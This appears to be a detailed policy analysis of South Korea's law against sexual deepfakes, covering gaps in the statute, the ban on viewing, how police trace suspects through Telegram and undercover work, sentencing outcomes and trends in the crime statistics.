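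For now this gap probably matters most for celebrities, because a generator cannot reproduce a particular classmate's likeness unless someone gives it a photograph of her. Celebrities were the victims in about a quarter of the cases in Jo Hye-min's study of 152 first-instance judgments, which 백 and 박 also summarise. An awkward case falls in between, where someone trains a model on a classmate's photographs and then asks for new pictures in words. The photographs are clearly a source, but it is less clear that the result is an edited version of any of them.

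Article 14-2 may not cover a sexual image generated without a photograph of the person, but the provider of a hosted image generator can refuse to draw a named singer naked whether or not the user uploads one.

The second gap does not involve image generators, so safeguards in them would not close it. Someone posts an ordinary photograph of a woman, often from her Instagram account, together with her personal details and a sex video of somebody else, so that people think she is the woman in the video. 백 and 박 write that Article 14-2 does not apply, because nobody has edited her photograph into a sexual form. They consider the harm at least as great as that of a composite, because her face is clear and strangers know how to find her. The poster may still break a general law against distributing obscene material online, but the maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won.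 Closing this gap would take a change in the law or a broader reading of it.

### Whether viewers should be punished

Supporters of the ban argue that makers would have less reason to produce fakes if fewer people wanted them. 이 (2024), in a law journal article, cites Security Hero's count of about 1,595 fake videos of a single Korean singer, with roughly 5.6 million views. That is a large audience, but many of the viewers were probably outside Korea, where the ban cannot reach them. Demand matters more directly in the closed rooms. Han found that offenders who did not know each other often divided up the work, with some going online to find someone who would make a fake for them. Such an image would not exist without the person who asked for it, but it is harder to say the same of a member who only looks at an existing image.

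The other argument is that viewing a fake adds to the victim's harm, whether or not it creates demand. A fake harms its victim partly because people look at it, so each new viewer makes the harm worse. The size of the audience shocked the doctoral student in the Associated Press story, for instance. Han describes the interest at stake as a person's right not to be made a sexual object against their will. On that view, a viewer takes part in the wrong even if he pays nothing and encourages nobody.

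That is the stronger argument, because it holds even if the ban never reduces the number of fakes. It also explains why the maximum penalty is the same as for possessing or viewing illegally filmed footage. Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese campaign group, visited police and victim support centres in Seoul in September 2025. It praises Korea for criminalising every stage from filming and editing to distribution, viewing and threats, and wants Japan to learn from the Korean system.

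Critics can object that viewing is too hard to prove, because someone who only views deepfakes leaves fewer traces than someone who makes and posts them. Police already struggled to investigate the people who made and distributed them. Kim reports in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that police suspended 55 of 144 investigations under Article 14-2 in 2023, or 38.2 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for digital sex crimes as a whole.

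Possession is easier to prove, though, as the 195 files on the defendant's phone showed. That autumn, lawmakers also extended undercover investigations to cases with adult victims. The ban will probably catch people who keep collections far more often than people who only look, and police will discover many of the collectors after seizing their phones over something else.

A broader objection is that the offence covers too much. The same paragraph covers viewing a fake briefly and keeping a collection of thousands, and Jeong wants the law to distinguish more carefully among the people involved in a fake and their degrees of blame. The wording could also catch a friend who saves a screenshot to warn the victim, because the paragraph, as the Supreme Court quotes it, has no exception for evidence. The friend would have to rely on the Criminal Act's general defence for justified acts.

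The Asia Business Daily's *Evaluation of Digital Sex Crime Legislation and Platform Liability* answered a similar objection to the 2020 offence for real footage by saying that society agreed on the need for strong punishment, though it accepted that people might debate whether the penalty was proportionate. Since agreement does not make a penalty proportionate, a better answer is that three years is the maximum, a judge can impose a fine instead, and prosecutors have to prove knowledge. This answer works for Article 14-2 but not for the child-protection law, under which even viewing carries at least a year in prison.

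The hardest objection to answer is that a ban on viewing could give a criminal record to many pupils who opened a picture that was going around their class. According to Human Rights Now, teenagers made up 80 percent of suspects in deepfake sex crimes in 2024 and 60 percent in the first half of 2025. Those figures cover all such crimes and don't show how many suspects had only viewed an image.

The government replied that youth and curiosity are no excuse. In The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said that many offenders were minors who did not realise how serious a crime it was to make and distribute fakes. If that is right, a longer sentence will not deter them until someone tells them about it. The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024) reported that the government planned to have schools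 and youth facilities teach teenagers that watching such material is a serious crime.

백 and 박 doubt that ignorance is the main problem. They read an Education Ministry survey from late 2024 as evidence that teenagers already know that digital sex crimes are wrong and how much they hurt victims. The students' top three answers on what would help prevent sexual deepfakes were education and changing attitudes (85.5 percent), quick and certain punishment (79.8 percent), and technical countermeasures (55.5 percent).

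## How police identify suspects and what foreign platforms hand over

Four in five students in that survey wanted quick and certain punishment. Before anyone can be punished, police usually have to identify the person behind an anonymous account on a foreign service. In the year from November 2024, they cleared about 80 percent of the sexual deepfake crimes they recorded, far more than victims had come to expect before the scandal. But those records probably seldom include people who only view the images.

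### From a report to an account

An investigation usually begins when the victim, a school or someone who comes across the images reports them. Guidance from a state institute, which 백 and 박 reproduce, advises people who recognise an acquaintance in a sexual deepfake to consult a support centre or report it themselves, and not to message the victim. Victims suffer again each time someone they know asks "is this you?"

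In a school case, police may have a name on the first day because the suspect showed classmates the picture. They usually have less to start with in a Telegram case, since members of a room can conceal their identities with account names.

Someone then has to save the evidence, ideally the image, the account that posted it, the link to the room and the time. There may be little time to do this, as 19 large rooms disappeared within five days in August 2024. Deleting an image too early can also destroy the investigators' best lead, though victims naturally want it gone quickly. During the scandal, the Seoul city government opened a KakaoTalk counselling channel where two staff members explained how to report and how to collect evidence.

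Police next ask the platform who holds the account. The most useful answer is a phone number or an IP address, which identifies an internet connection at a particular moment. If either is Korean, a Korean phone or internet company can usually match it to a customer. But that customer may be a parent or a school, and a user who routes traffic through another country won't show a Korean IP address. Police therefore often need the suspect's phone as well.

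### What Telegram hands over

For years Korean police got little help from Telegram. In June 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Rampant Sexual Exploitation and Drug Crimes on 'Telegram'... User Numbers Actually Increasing* quoted a police official who said that the company did not cooperate and that detectives looked for conversations left on phones. Detectives can use this method only after they have found a phone to search.

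In August 2024 French police detained Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov. On 23 September he announced a new privacy policy. *Telegram Changes Privacy Policy*, a note by the cybersecurity company Arete, reproduces the key passage. If Telegram receives a valid order from judicial authorities confirming that a user is a suspect in a criminal case involving a breach of its terms, it will carry out a legal analysis and "may disclose your IP address and phone number". The passage does not commit Telegram to disclosing this data, and it does not offer users' messages or records of what they viewed.

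Korean police set up a hotline with Telegram that same month and were soon exchanging about three inquiries and answers a day with the company, according to *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (The Korea Times, 2025). Telegram replied within 24 hours and reportedly complied with more than 90 percent of the inquiries. *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025) reports that by the end of June 2025, police put the compliance rate since October at over 95 percent. They had received more than 1,000 sets of user data, including subscriber details and IP logs. Police have to submit requests in a set format, and Telegram checks each one against its own policies and international law.

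Police used account data from Telegram to catch a key operator of a group chat whose crimes had 234 victims. It was the first time that information from Telegram had led them to an offender. In May 2025, police in South Gyeongsang province caught a high school student who had made and distributed deepfakes, along with 23 other people in the ring. The police had combined help from Telegram with an undercover operation, so it's hard to tell how much the account data contributed.

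Telegram also shared more data with authorities in other countries. Worldwide, it handed over data on 22,777 users in the first three months of 2025, up from 5,826 in the same period of 2024, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. Korean police had opened their own investigation of the company in early September 2024, but both Korean newspaper accounts attribute the change to Durov's arrest in France. Korea's higher clearance rate may therefore owe much to the French police. Telegram's cooperation is also largely voluntary, and Uren (2025), in *Telegram Is Cooperating with Authorities, for Now*, thought it was too early to tell whether it would last.

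### The requests that go unanswered

Results from foreign services as a whole are much worse. Police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platform operators and received answers to about 15,466, or 58 percent, according to figures from the August 2026 forum that The Korea Times reported.

Companies other than Telegram probably account for most of that shortfall. At three inquiries a day, Telegram would receive about 1,100 a year, a small part of the total, and it answers nearly all of them. The two sets of figures may cover different periods and offences, but the gap between 58 and 95 percent is too wide for those differences to matter much.

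Police and experts worry that offenders are moving to those companies. The Korea Times named Signal, SimpleX Chat and Viber as the likely destinations and reported that police had trouble getting help from their operators. Signal's encryption also makes it nearly impossible to recover conversations through forensic analysis. So far the evidence for this move is mostly warnings. Many offenders stayed on Telegram long after it began to cooperate, including three people whom police caught running channels there between September 2025 and April 2026.

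Korean police can ask a foreign platform for information but cannot compel it to answer. Choung Wan, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told the newspaper that the police have no direct jurisdiction over overseas platforms. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, partly solves this problem for its members. By November 2025, 81 countries had ratified it, including the United States and Japan. The Council invited Korea to join in 2023, but Korea had not done so when the forum met.

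백 and 박 explain what members gain. One member can ask another to preserve stored data quickly, before anyone deletes it. The other country then keeps the data for at least 60 days, which gives the first country time to prepare a formal request for it. The other country can help even if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, which is useful to Korea because few countries punish viewing a sexual deepfake of an adult. Every member also runs a 24-hour contact point.

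Joining would help most with companies in member countries that keep useful records, and much less with companies based elsewhere or apps designed to store almost nothing about their users. Cho Seung-no, the Seoul police team leader, urged the government to join and proposed "Korean desks", liaison offices in the countries where the big platforms are based. Choung hoped for a newer United Nations convention with similar powers, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

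### Going undercover

Investigators can also enter chat rooms undercover. Korean law lets them conceal that they are police or, with a court's permission, assume a false identity. Lawmakers introduced these powers in September 2021 for sexual crimes against minors. In October 2024 they allowed officers to start a concealed investigation and obtain approval afterwards, which helps when a room may disappear overnight.

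In November 2024, the Assembly approved extending undercover investigations to cases with adult victims, and the change took effect in June 2025. Before then, members of a chat room could rule out an undercover officer as long as they targeted only adults.

Police carried out 377 undercover operations in the six months from 17 November 2025, booking 181 suspects and detaining 17, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). Those figures cover all online sexual crime, not just deepfakes. Over the same period police booked 1,506 people in total and detained 87. Undercover work therefore accounted for 12 percent of the booked suspects but about 20 percent of the detained ones, probably because police aim it at operators and persistent distributors.

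One group of suspects ran channels that posted people's personal details alongside sexual material and false accusations to shame them. Police used undercover work to catch operators of these channels and sent them to prosecutors in custody (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*).

The method takes a lot of labour. Police found fewer than one suspect for every two of the 377 operations, though some operations may still have been running when the six months ended. Entry rules presumably slow the work further. One room in 2024 demanded 300 illegal photographs from each applicant, a rule that makes it hard for a police officer to join.

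### The officer from Dongdaemun

The case of the Seoul police officer with more than 400 alleged deepfakes of people he knew began in Busan, where police were investigating a Telegram room whose members allegedly shared sexual deepfakes. In December 2025 a court allowed them to investigate under a false identity, according to *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속* (채, 2026). Jung writes that an investigator joined the room and followed it for several months before identifying one member as a suspected distributor. The suspect worked in the traffic division of Dongdaemun Police Station in Seoul.

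Police seized his phone and other belongings in August 2026, and forensic analysis found about 5,600 files. Besides the deepfakes, there were roughly 1,600 items of child sexual exploitation material and 1,300 illegally filmed videos. Police detained him on 16 September, nine months after the court had approved the operation, and he reportedly confessed.

*AI 성착취물 제작·유포한 현직 경찰...입직 전부터 범행* (윤, 2026) reports that a serving police officer allegedly made fakes from March 2022 to July 2026 but shared them on Telegram only between August 2025 and April 2026. For almost three and a half years, investigators had no posts of his to find, and the women in the pictures probably did not know the fakes existed. Police found him only after he began sharing them, and he allegedly kept making fakes for about three months after he stopped sharing. If his AI applications ran on company servers, the providers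 could have checked his requests from the start.

Police had already investigated him for a similar offence before they hired him in April 2024. Prosecutors gave him a suspended indictment, meaning they considered the offence established but chose not to charge him. He allegedly kept offending.

### What the police figures count

After the forensic search, police book the person, or formally register them as a suspect. English-language reports often call this an arrest, although police detain only a small minority of those they book. The clearance rate is the share of recorded cases in which police have identified a suspect.

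In November 2025 police published results for a year-long crackdown on digital sexual violence, a category that includes deepfakes, hidden-camera filming and child sexual exploitation material. The number of detained deepfake suspects in the table comes from Moon, and the other figures come from Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025).

| November 2024 to October 2025 | Deepfake-related crimes | All digital sexual violence |
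|---|---|---|
| Crimes recorded | 1,827 | 4,413 |
| Cases cleared | 1,462 (80.0%) | 3,411 (77.3%) |
| Suspects booked | 1,438 | 3,557 |
| Suspects detained | 72 | 221 |

Police also gave a lower figure of 1,553, which covers only false video offences under Article 14-2. Speakers at the August 2026 forum used it as the figure for deepfake-related offences. Police listed the other 274 deepfake-related crimes, which fell under the child-protection law, with the rest of the child sexual exploitation material. The Korea Herald reported that police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories, but that can't be right, because the four categories in the release add up to exactly 4,413.

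A composite of a 16-year-old that fails the child-protection law's test counts as an ordinary false video. The 1,553 therefore probably include many school cases, and 274 is not a full count of the deepfakes that showed minors.

The 80 percent clearance rate looks like a large improvement on 2023, when police suspended 38.2 percent of their Article 14-2 investigations and so could have cleared at most about 62 percent. Deepfake cases also used to be unusually hard to clear, but in 2024–25 police cleared a slightly larger share of them than of other digital sex crimes, for which the rate was 75 percent.

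Telegram's cooperation and the extra police effort during the crackdown must explain part of this improvement. But the change in the law would have raised the rate even if detective work had stayed the same. When police find deepfakes on a suspect's phone, they can now record a possession offence and clear it the same day. Before October 2024, possessing deepfakes of adults couldn't add a solved case to the statistics.

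Timing affects the rate too. Between January and 25 October 2024, police received 964 reports and booked 506 suspects, or 52 per 100 reports, according to The Korea Times. In 2023 they booked 67 per 100. The rate probably fell because more than half of the 2024 reports came in after the crackdown started in late August, and investigators had not had time to work through them. Some of those cases may have led to bookings after 1 November, which would have raised the following year's clearance count. Police probably identify deepfake suspects more often than in 2023, but by less than the figures suggest.

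### Getting the images removed

Police can identify the person who posted an image and still fail to get it off the internet. They send removal requests to the media standards commission, which acts under a Network Act provision banning the online distribution of obscene and other illegal material. During the 2024–25 crackdown, police asked the commission to delete or block 36,135 videos of all kinds. In the six months from 17 November 2025, they sent 37,687 requests to the commission, the support centre for victims and other bodies, about twice as many per month.

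The commission then asks the site or platform to act. In 2024 it made 23,107 of these requests about sexual deepfakes alone. Kim Byung-joon, who leads the commission's work against the spread of such material, told the forum that there is "no practical way to compel" overseas sites, so the commission often has to rely on Korean internet providers to block access.

Site operators learned to get round the blocks with content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of a website on many servers so that pages load faster. Visitors in Korea can load the page from one of those copies even if their internet provider blocks the original server. An amendment to the Network Act now requires these companies to help prevent the distribution of illegal material. In June 2026, police presented the amendment as recent and said they still expected more effective blocking, but by their own dates lawmakers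 passed it in January 2024 and it took effect that July.

The American Take It Down Act may achieve more. Since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove, within 48 hours, sexual images posted without consent. Korean police plan to use it when they ask hosting companies to delete material, including material showing adults, for which they previously had less to rely on. Korea would then benefit from another country's pressure, as it did with Telegram's account data.

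Catching a site's operator is slower but avoids the problem with blocking. In the first half of 2026, police detained two people who had run eight sites with sexual exploitation material and earned money from prostitution and gambling advertisements.

### Why viewers are hardest to find

Police had not cleared 365, or one in five, of the deepfake-related crimes recorded for 2024–25. That count excludes cases where the victim never learns of an image or decides not to report it, and cases where someone makes fakes for years without showing them to anyone.

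A person who only views the images is even harder to detect. A victim may know which account posted a fake, but not who looked at it. Telegram's policy requires an order confirming that a user is a suspect, and police have little basis for one if the user has never posted. Belonging to the room may be enough for police to start an inquiry, but identifying every member takes a long time. Police in Daejeon caught two teenagers in late 2024 for making and distributing deepfakes in a Telegram group, and in March 2025 they were still trying to identify around 200 other members.

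Viewers who pay are easier to trace because they have to deal with a seller, which can leave records that a free chat room does not. In September 2024, police in southern Gyeonggi announced that they had caught 24 people who bought and watched deepfakes, along with the three teenagers who sold them. The ban took effect a month later, so police presumably relied on the child-protection law.

The Education Ministry's survey of late 2024 gives a rough idea of how many viewers police miss. Of 2,145 students in the first two years of middle and high school, 4.7 percent, or about 100, had seen a sexual deepfake. Many of them may have committed no offence, since they could have seen one by accident or before the ban. But over the following year, police booked only 1,438 people of any age nationwide for all kinds of deepfake crime.

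The students' answers also explain why most viewers leave so little evidence. About half of those who had seen a deepfake found it on an online community site, and 30 percent on a video-sharing platform. Another 11 percent saw it because a friend showed it to them on a phone. In that case, the viewer's own phone contains no trace of the image, and a prosecutor would need the friend to testify.

Police could detect more viewing if they could search a suspect's device remotely and in secret. According to 백 and 박, the researcher Ryu Bu-gon wants Korea to consider such "online searches", which France, Germany, Britain and the United States already permit in some form. Germany reserves them for serious crimes and France for organised crime. Viewing a sexual deepfake, which carries a maximum sentence of three years, is hard to fit into either category, and police would still need a reason to suspect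 a particular person before searching their device.

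## What happens to those who are caught

Most of the people police catch are teenagers, and some are too young to prosecute. From January to November 2024, police booked 573 suspects for deepfake sex crimes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Of these, 463 (80.8 percent) were teenagers, and 94 (16.4 percent) were aged 10 to 13. Korean courts cannot criminally punish anyone under 14.

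The teenage share of suspects has fallen. Police booked 963 people in the first crackdown, from 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025, as 설 reports in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. Teenagers made up 669 of them (69 percent), including 72 under 14, and only 15 suspects were 40 or older. From November 2024 to October 2025, about 62 percent of suspects (895 people) were teenagers and 30 percent were in their twenties, according to The Korea Herald.

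Police were catching more adults, but no fewer teenagers. The 2024 panic over deepfakes in schools probably brought in many cases where the victim could name a classmate, while later cases may have depended more on undercover work and seized phones.

### Under 14, under 19 and adult

Where police send a case depends on the suspect's age. In July 2026, police in southern Gyeonggi caught eight boys who had made and shared sexual deepfakes of girls at the same middle school. Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작* (2026) reports ten victims. Police sent the four boys aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to the juvenile division of a court.

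A juvenile judge can order protective measures for children aged 10 to 13. These range from parental supervision and probation to, for those aged 12 or over, up to two years in a juvenile training school. None of them counts as a criminal conviction.

Prosecutors can charge suspects aged 14 to 18 in a criminal court, send the case to a juvenile judge, who can order the same protective measures, or suspend the indictment. A criminal court can also transfer a case to the juvenile division. If the criminal court imprisons someone still under 19, it normally sets a minimum and a maximum term, and the authorities can release the prisoner after the minimum.

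Adults go to criminal court. The sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes that took effect in January 2021 cover only defendants aged 19 or over, so they give judges no recommended range for teenagers. That version also predates the possession and viewing offence.

Students can also face school discipline, which can take effect before a criminal case is resolved. In May 2026, a high school student in South Chungcheong province allegedly made and distributed sexual deepfakes of three classmates. By 22 July, police had sent the case to prosecutors without detaining the student, and the school violence committee had reportedly ordered a transfer to another school, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*.

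### From booking to trial

Police detained 59 of the 963 people they booked in the first crackdown, or 6 percent, and 72 of the 1,438 they booked in the year from November 2024, or 5 percent. These rates are close to those from before the ban. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake* cites police statistics for Article 14-2 that show suspects in custody in 8 of the 130 cases sent to prosecutors in 2021 (6 percent), 5 of 88 in 2022 (6 percent) and 2 of 71 in 2023 (3 percent). The English version of the table labels the remaining cases "Imprisonment", but the Korean original lists them as cases without detention.

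Detention before trial is meant to stop suspects from fleeing or destroying evidence, and Korean law allows it for juveniles only when it is unavoidable, so a low detention rate doesn't mean that the authorities treat the crime lightly. Police seem to use it mainly in organised cases, such as the Inha University case, in which they detained eight of the 15 men.

Much less is known about what prosecutors do next. The police results stop at booking and detention, and the available court figures start at indictment. Neither covers suspended indictments or cases that prosecutors send to juvenile court.

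The gap between police referrals and court cases under Article 14-2 looks large. Police sent prosecutors 289 cases from 2021 to 2023, but Supreme Court data that 백 and 박 cite list only 87 people indicted under the article and dealt with by the courts between June 2020 and June 2024. Some of the difference must come from counting rules, because Han Min-kyung found 129 defendants in judgments on the same article. Even so, many cases probably ended in juvenile court, in a suspended indictment or in a trial for a more serious crime.

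### What courts did before the ban

백 and 박 also summarise the sentencing figures from Han's study and from Jo Hye-min's study of 152 judgments. The most common outcome in all three sets of figures was a suspended sentence, a prison term that the offender serves only if he breaks its conditions, usually by committing another crime.

| Outcome | Supreme Court data (87 people) | Han's study (129 defendants) | Jo's study (152 judgments) |
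|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 24 people (28%) | 22% | 42.8% |
| Suspended prison sentence | 34 people (39%) | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Fine | 14 people (16%) | Not given | 6.9% |
| Acquittal or deferred sentence | 4 people (5%) | Not given | 3.1% |

Eleven people in the Supreme Court data fall outside these categories, and some of them may have gone to juvenile court. The higher prison rate in Jo's study may reflect a more serious mix of cases, since about one in nine offenders was not dealt with under the sexual crimes act. Jo also found that judges seemed to give more weight to factors such as a clean record than to the effect on the victim.

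Only 15.9 percent of the offenders in Jo's study were teenagers. The true share may be higher, because the judgments did not state ages and Jo inferred them from passages where judges treated youth as a reason for leniency. But teenagers make up 60 to 80 percent of booked suspects, and the gap is so large that most teenagers whom police catch probably never receive a criminal sentence.

These figures mostly describe the old law. The Supreme Court data end in June 2024, and Han's study dates from the same year.

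### The missing count of viewers

We don't know how many people courts have punished only for possessing or viewing a sexual deepfake, although that is the offence the 2024 ban created. The results that police published in 2025 and 2026 combine makers, distributors, buyers and viewers in one total. Police or court records may contain a separate count.

Individual cases are little help in predicting the sentence for possession alone. The Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling on possession settled an important point about the new offence, but the man whose 195 old fakes led to it also faced charges of selling child sexual exploitation material and distributing illegally filmed footage.

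The closest case to a possession-only prosecution ended in an acquittal, which a court in Cheonan, south of Seoul, announced on 8 June 2026. The defendant, a man in his twenties, had paid 20,000 won (about $13) for pictures that combined female celebrities' faces with other women's naked bodies. Herald Corp reports that prosecutors had charged him under the harsher child-protection law.

The court held that that law did not cover the pictures because no real child appeared in them. It added that being in an idol group does not make it common knowledge that a singer is under 19. The judges also noted that the pictures were so poorly made that anyone could easily tell they were composites (지, 2026, *10대 아이돌 알몸 합성사진 구매한 20대*).

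Neither poor quality nor the victim's age is a defence under Article 14-2, so prosecutors might have won with the lesser charge of buying or possessing a false video. In the case that led to the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on composites of minors, they had included a false video charge as an alternative, and the defendant was convicted on it. Neither report of the Cheonan case mentions an alternative charge or gives the date of the purchase. If the man bought the pictures before 16 October 2024 and no longer had them by then, he had not committed the new offence.

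A case under the older ban on possessing illegally filmed footage gives a rough idea of how a court might treat a minor deepfake case. *Summary order with a fine of 2 million won → Sentence postponed* (2025), from the law firm Daeryun, describes a 30-year-old man who had downloaded such footage. A court in Gwangju considered fining him 2 million won but deferred the sentence, partly because most of the files had failed to download properly. Law firms advertise their successes, so this outcome may be milder than usual.

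### Sentences in 2026

The case of the graduate student who made 1,141 fakes may show most clearly what the amendment changed for people who make deepfakes. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, although his lawyer says there is no sign that he distributed any of the fakes. If that is right, he would probably have gone free under the old law. Seoul Shinmun's *대학원 연구실 동료들 얼굴로 딥페이크 성 착취물 1141개 만든 중국인 유학생* (2026) adds that he must complete 40 hours of treatment and faces a five-year ban on certain jobs.

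Both sides appealed. At a hearing on 17 November, prosecutors asked for three years, as 김 (2026) reports in *동료 얼굴로 딥페이크 1000개 이상 만든 中 유학생*. The defence pointed out that the defendant had deposited 49 million won (about $32,000) with the court for the seven victims. None of them had collected the money, and their lawyer called the deposit a clumsy attempt to get a shorter sentence. The appeal court is due to rule on 15 December 2026.

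On 16 September, a court in Incheon jailed the teenager who had made fakes of five teachers for at least 18 months and at most two years. 김 (2026), in *교사 5명 얼굴로 불법 합성물 만든 10대 징역형 법정구속*, reports that he had 11 victims in total and made fakes of them on 35 occasions. He also gave a fake of a middle school girl to the operator of an "acquaintance humiliation" room to get in.

The judge stressed that the images of the teachers came with their real names, ages, school and subjects. Edaily's *앨범 촬영조차 두렵다* (2026) reports that at a June hearing before the same judge, apparently in this case, a teacher described being afraid to pose for the school yearbook and relying on counselling and medication to get through the day. Prosecutors had asked for a minimum of two years and a maximum of three and a half. The local teachers' union considered even that too low.

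People who made or spread fakes of celebrities received very different sentences:

- The Daegu High Court gave two years and six months to a man who made deepfakes of two members of the girl group aespa and sold them, according to Kim (2026), in *Person Who Distributed Deepfake Videos of Girl Group aespa Sentenced*. 이 (2026), in *카리나·윈터 딥페이크 제작자 징역 2년 6개월*, reports that he also has to complete 80 hours of treatment and may not work with children for seven years.
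- The man in Uijeongbu who made about 330 fakes and ran a Telegram room got 18 months, suspended for three years, as Helena-son reported.
- An office worker in Ulsan who made and distributed nude images of girl group members got six months, suspended for two years, according to K-Soul (2026), in *Office Worker in His 30s Gets Suspended Prison Term*.

Selling the videos may explain why the aespa case ended in prison. It is harder to explain why a student who, according to his lawyer, distributed nothing was imprisoned while a man who ran a chat room stayed free. The number of images may have mattered, or that the student worked alongside his victims. The aespa members' agency has counted 12 people who received prison terms for deepfakes of its artists, as Kang (2026) reports in *SM Entertainment Says 12 Deepfake Offenders Got Prison Terms*. That number could include suspended sentences, which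 can also be called prison terms in Korean usage.

Milder cases can end in a fine. A 53-year-old official in Seoul took a colleague's photograph from the staff directory, used generative AI to make the two of them look like a couple, and posted the results on his social media profile four times. The woman was clothed, but the judge held that an image can be sexual under Article 14-2 without nudity, for example when tight clothing shows the shape of the body. Prosecutors had sought ten months in prison, but 박 (2026), in *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에*, reports a fine of 5 million won for the false video offence and another 1 million for defamation.

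The longest sentences usually cover other crimes or many victims. A technician who serviced computers at 19 schools in Busan copied about 220,000 photographs and videos from staff machines and made 20 deepfakes. His three-year sentence also covered illegal filming and possessing sexual exploitation material, according to Seoul Shinmun's *PC 점검한다더니* (2026). The main offender in the Seoul National University case received ten years at first instance, according to The Korea Times's *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years* (2024).

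*The fear of being exposed is harm enough* (2026), on a Korean legal website, describes a man who used a Telegram bot in mid-2024 to make eight deepfake videos of a woman. He saved them on an external drive, intending to distribute them. He is serving five years, though the sentence probably covers other victims too, since at least one more has sued him. In July 2026, a civil court in Seoul ordered him to pay the woman 12 million won in damages, even though he had not distributed the videos. Victims can therefore get compensation for the fear of exposure alone, if they know who made the fake and that person can pay.

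### Whether offenders think it is a joke

Cho Seung-no, the Seoul police team leader, told the August 2026 forum that many young people had treated these acts as entertainment to share with friends. The Korea Times reported that many young suspects claimed not to have realised the acts were a serious offence. Suspects have a reason to say so, but an officer who questions many of them may be able to tell when they are telling the truth.

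The Education Ministry's survey of students seems to support Cho. In it, 62.2 percent of middle school students and 47.7 percent of high school students said that people make deepfakes "as a prank". The Korea Herald's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* took this as a sign that many students do not know how serious the crime is.

The ministry's survey asked students what they thought caused deepfake crimes, so their answers describe other people's motives. A student can believe that classmates do this for a laugh and still know that it is illegal. In the same survey, 97.2 percent of students had heard of the school cases and 75 percent had felt anxious about them, including 85.9 percent of girls and 63.1 percent of boys.

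백 and 박, who doubt that ignorance is the main problem, also cite a 2023 survey in which 40.8 percent of young people had experienced digital sex crimes as a victim, an offender or both. But later in their study they say this figure covers online violence of every kind, including insults and exclusion from groups, so it is weak evidence about sexual deepfakes. They want schools to teach pupils as bystanders who could help the victim or refuse to pass an image on, rather than as possible victims or offenders.

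If offenders think of a fake as a joke, a longer maximum sentence will do little to stop them, because they don't expect to be sentenced at all. Arrests and publicity could plausibly convince people that it is not a joke, especially when pupils see what happens to someone they know. But the eight boys in Gyeonggi were caught almost two years after the scandal filled the news, so the message has not reached or persuaded everyone.

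Other offenders know that they are doing wrong. Members of some Telegram rooms encouraged each other to commit crimes together for *baedeokgam*, the thrill of breaking a moral rule, according to research that 백 and 박 cite. Lessons on why deepfakes are wrong would do little to deter them. 백 and 박 also write that offenders used to feel sure that they would not be caught and that the penalty would be light if they were. A higher clearance rate should make offenders less sure of escaping, but the many suspended sentences may still lead them to expect a light penalty.

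Speed matters too, and the courts are slow. The Incheon teenager made the fakes of his teachers in August 2024 and went to prison 25 months later, by which time many of his schoolmates would have left. A school committee can respond while schoolmates are still there to notice, but he escaped its punishment by dropping out before the hearing.

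## Whether the offence became less common

In June 2026 police announced that sexual deepfake crime had fallen. At about the same time, the media standards commission was handling fakes at a higher rate than in any earlier year. Police count crimes and suspects while the commission counts items online, so both trends can be real, but together they make it hard to tell whether the new law and the crackdown reduced the abuse.

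장 reports that police found fewer deepfake crimes in the six months from 17 November 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. Police did not say how large the decrease was. They credited the tougher law and their own crackdown, which they believed had taught people that deepfake crime is serious and always leads to punishment.

The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the commission received 17,378 sexual deepfakes for review from January to August 2026, 9.9 percent more than in the whole of 2025. At that rate the total for the year would be about 26,000, above the record of 23,109 set in 2024.

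### The figures side by side

Nobody can count sexual deepfakes directly, since many never leave the maker's phone. Every available figure depends on a victim reporting an image or turning to a support centre, police identifying a suspect, or someone asking the commission to deal with an image.

| Indicator | Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects booked | January–July 2024 | 178 | 25 |
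| Suspects booked | 28 August 2024–March 2025 | 963 | 136 |
| Suspects booked | November 2024–October 2025 | 1,438 | 120 |
| Suspects booked | January–July 2026 | 419 | 60 |
| Items at the commission | 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| Items at the commission | 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| Items at the commission | 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| Items at the commission | January–August 2026 | 17,378 | 2,172 |

Police bookings per month halved between the 2024–25 crackdown and 2026, while the monthly average of requests to the commission rose by 65 percent from 2025 to 2026. Both remain above their levels before the scandal. The Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Increase in Deepfake Sexual Crimes* reports 178 suspects for the first seven months of 2024, and police booked 2.4 times as many in the same months of 2026. The commission received nearly 6,500 requests in those months of 2024, about 930 a month, and its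 2026 rate is 2.3 times that.

The figure of 419 may leave out some deepfake cases. 조 (2026), in *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속*, reports that police booked 419 people for deepfake crimes from January to July and detained 17 of them. But 조 also describes the 419 as people whom police caught with the help of deepfake detection software. Many cases don't need such software, because a victim who recognises her own Instagram photograph already knows that the nude version is fake. If police left those cases out, the real total is higher and the fall is smaller. The 1,438 also included fakes of minors that police handled under the child-protection law, and the 419 may not include them.

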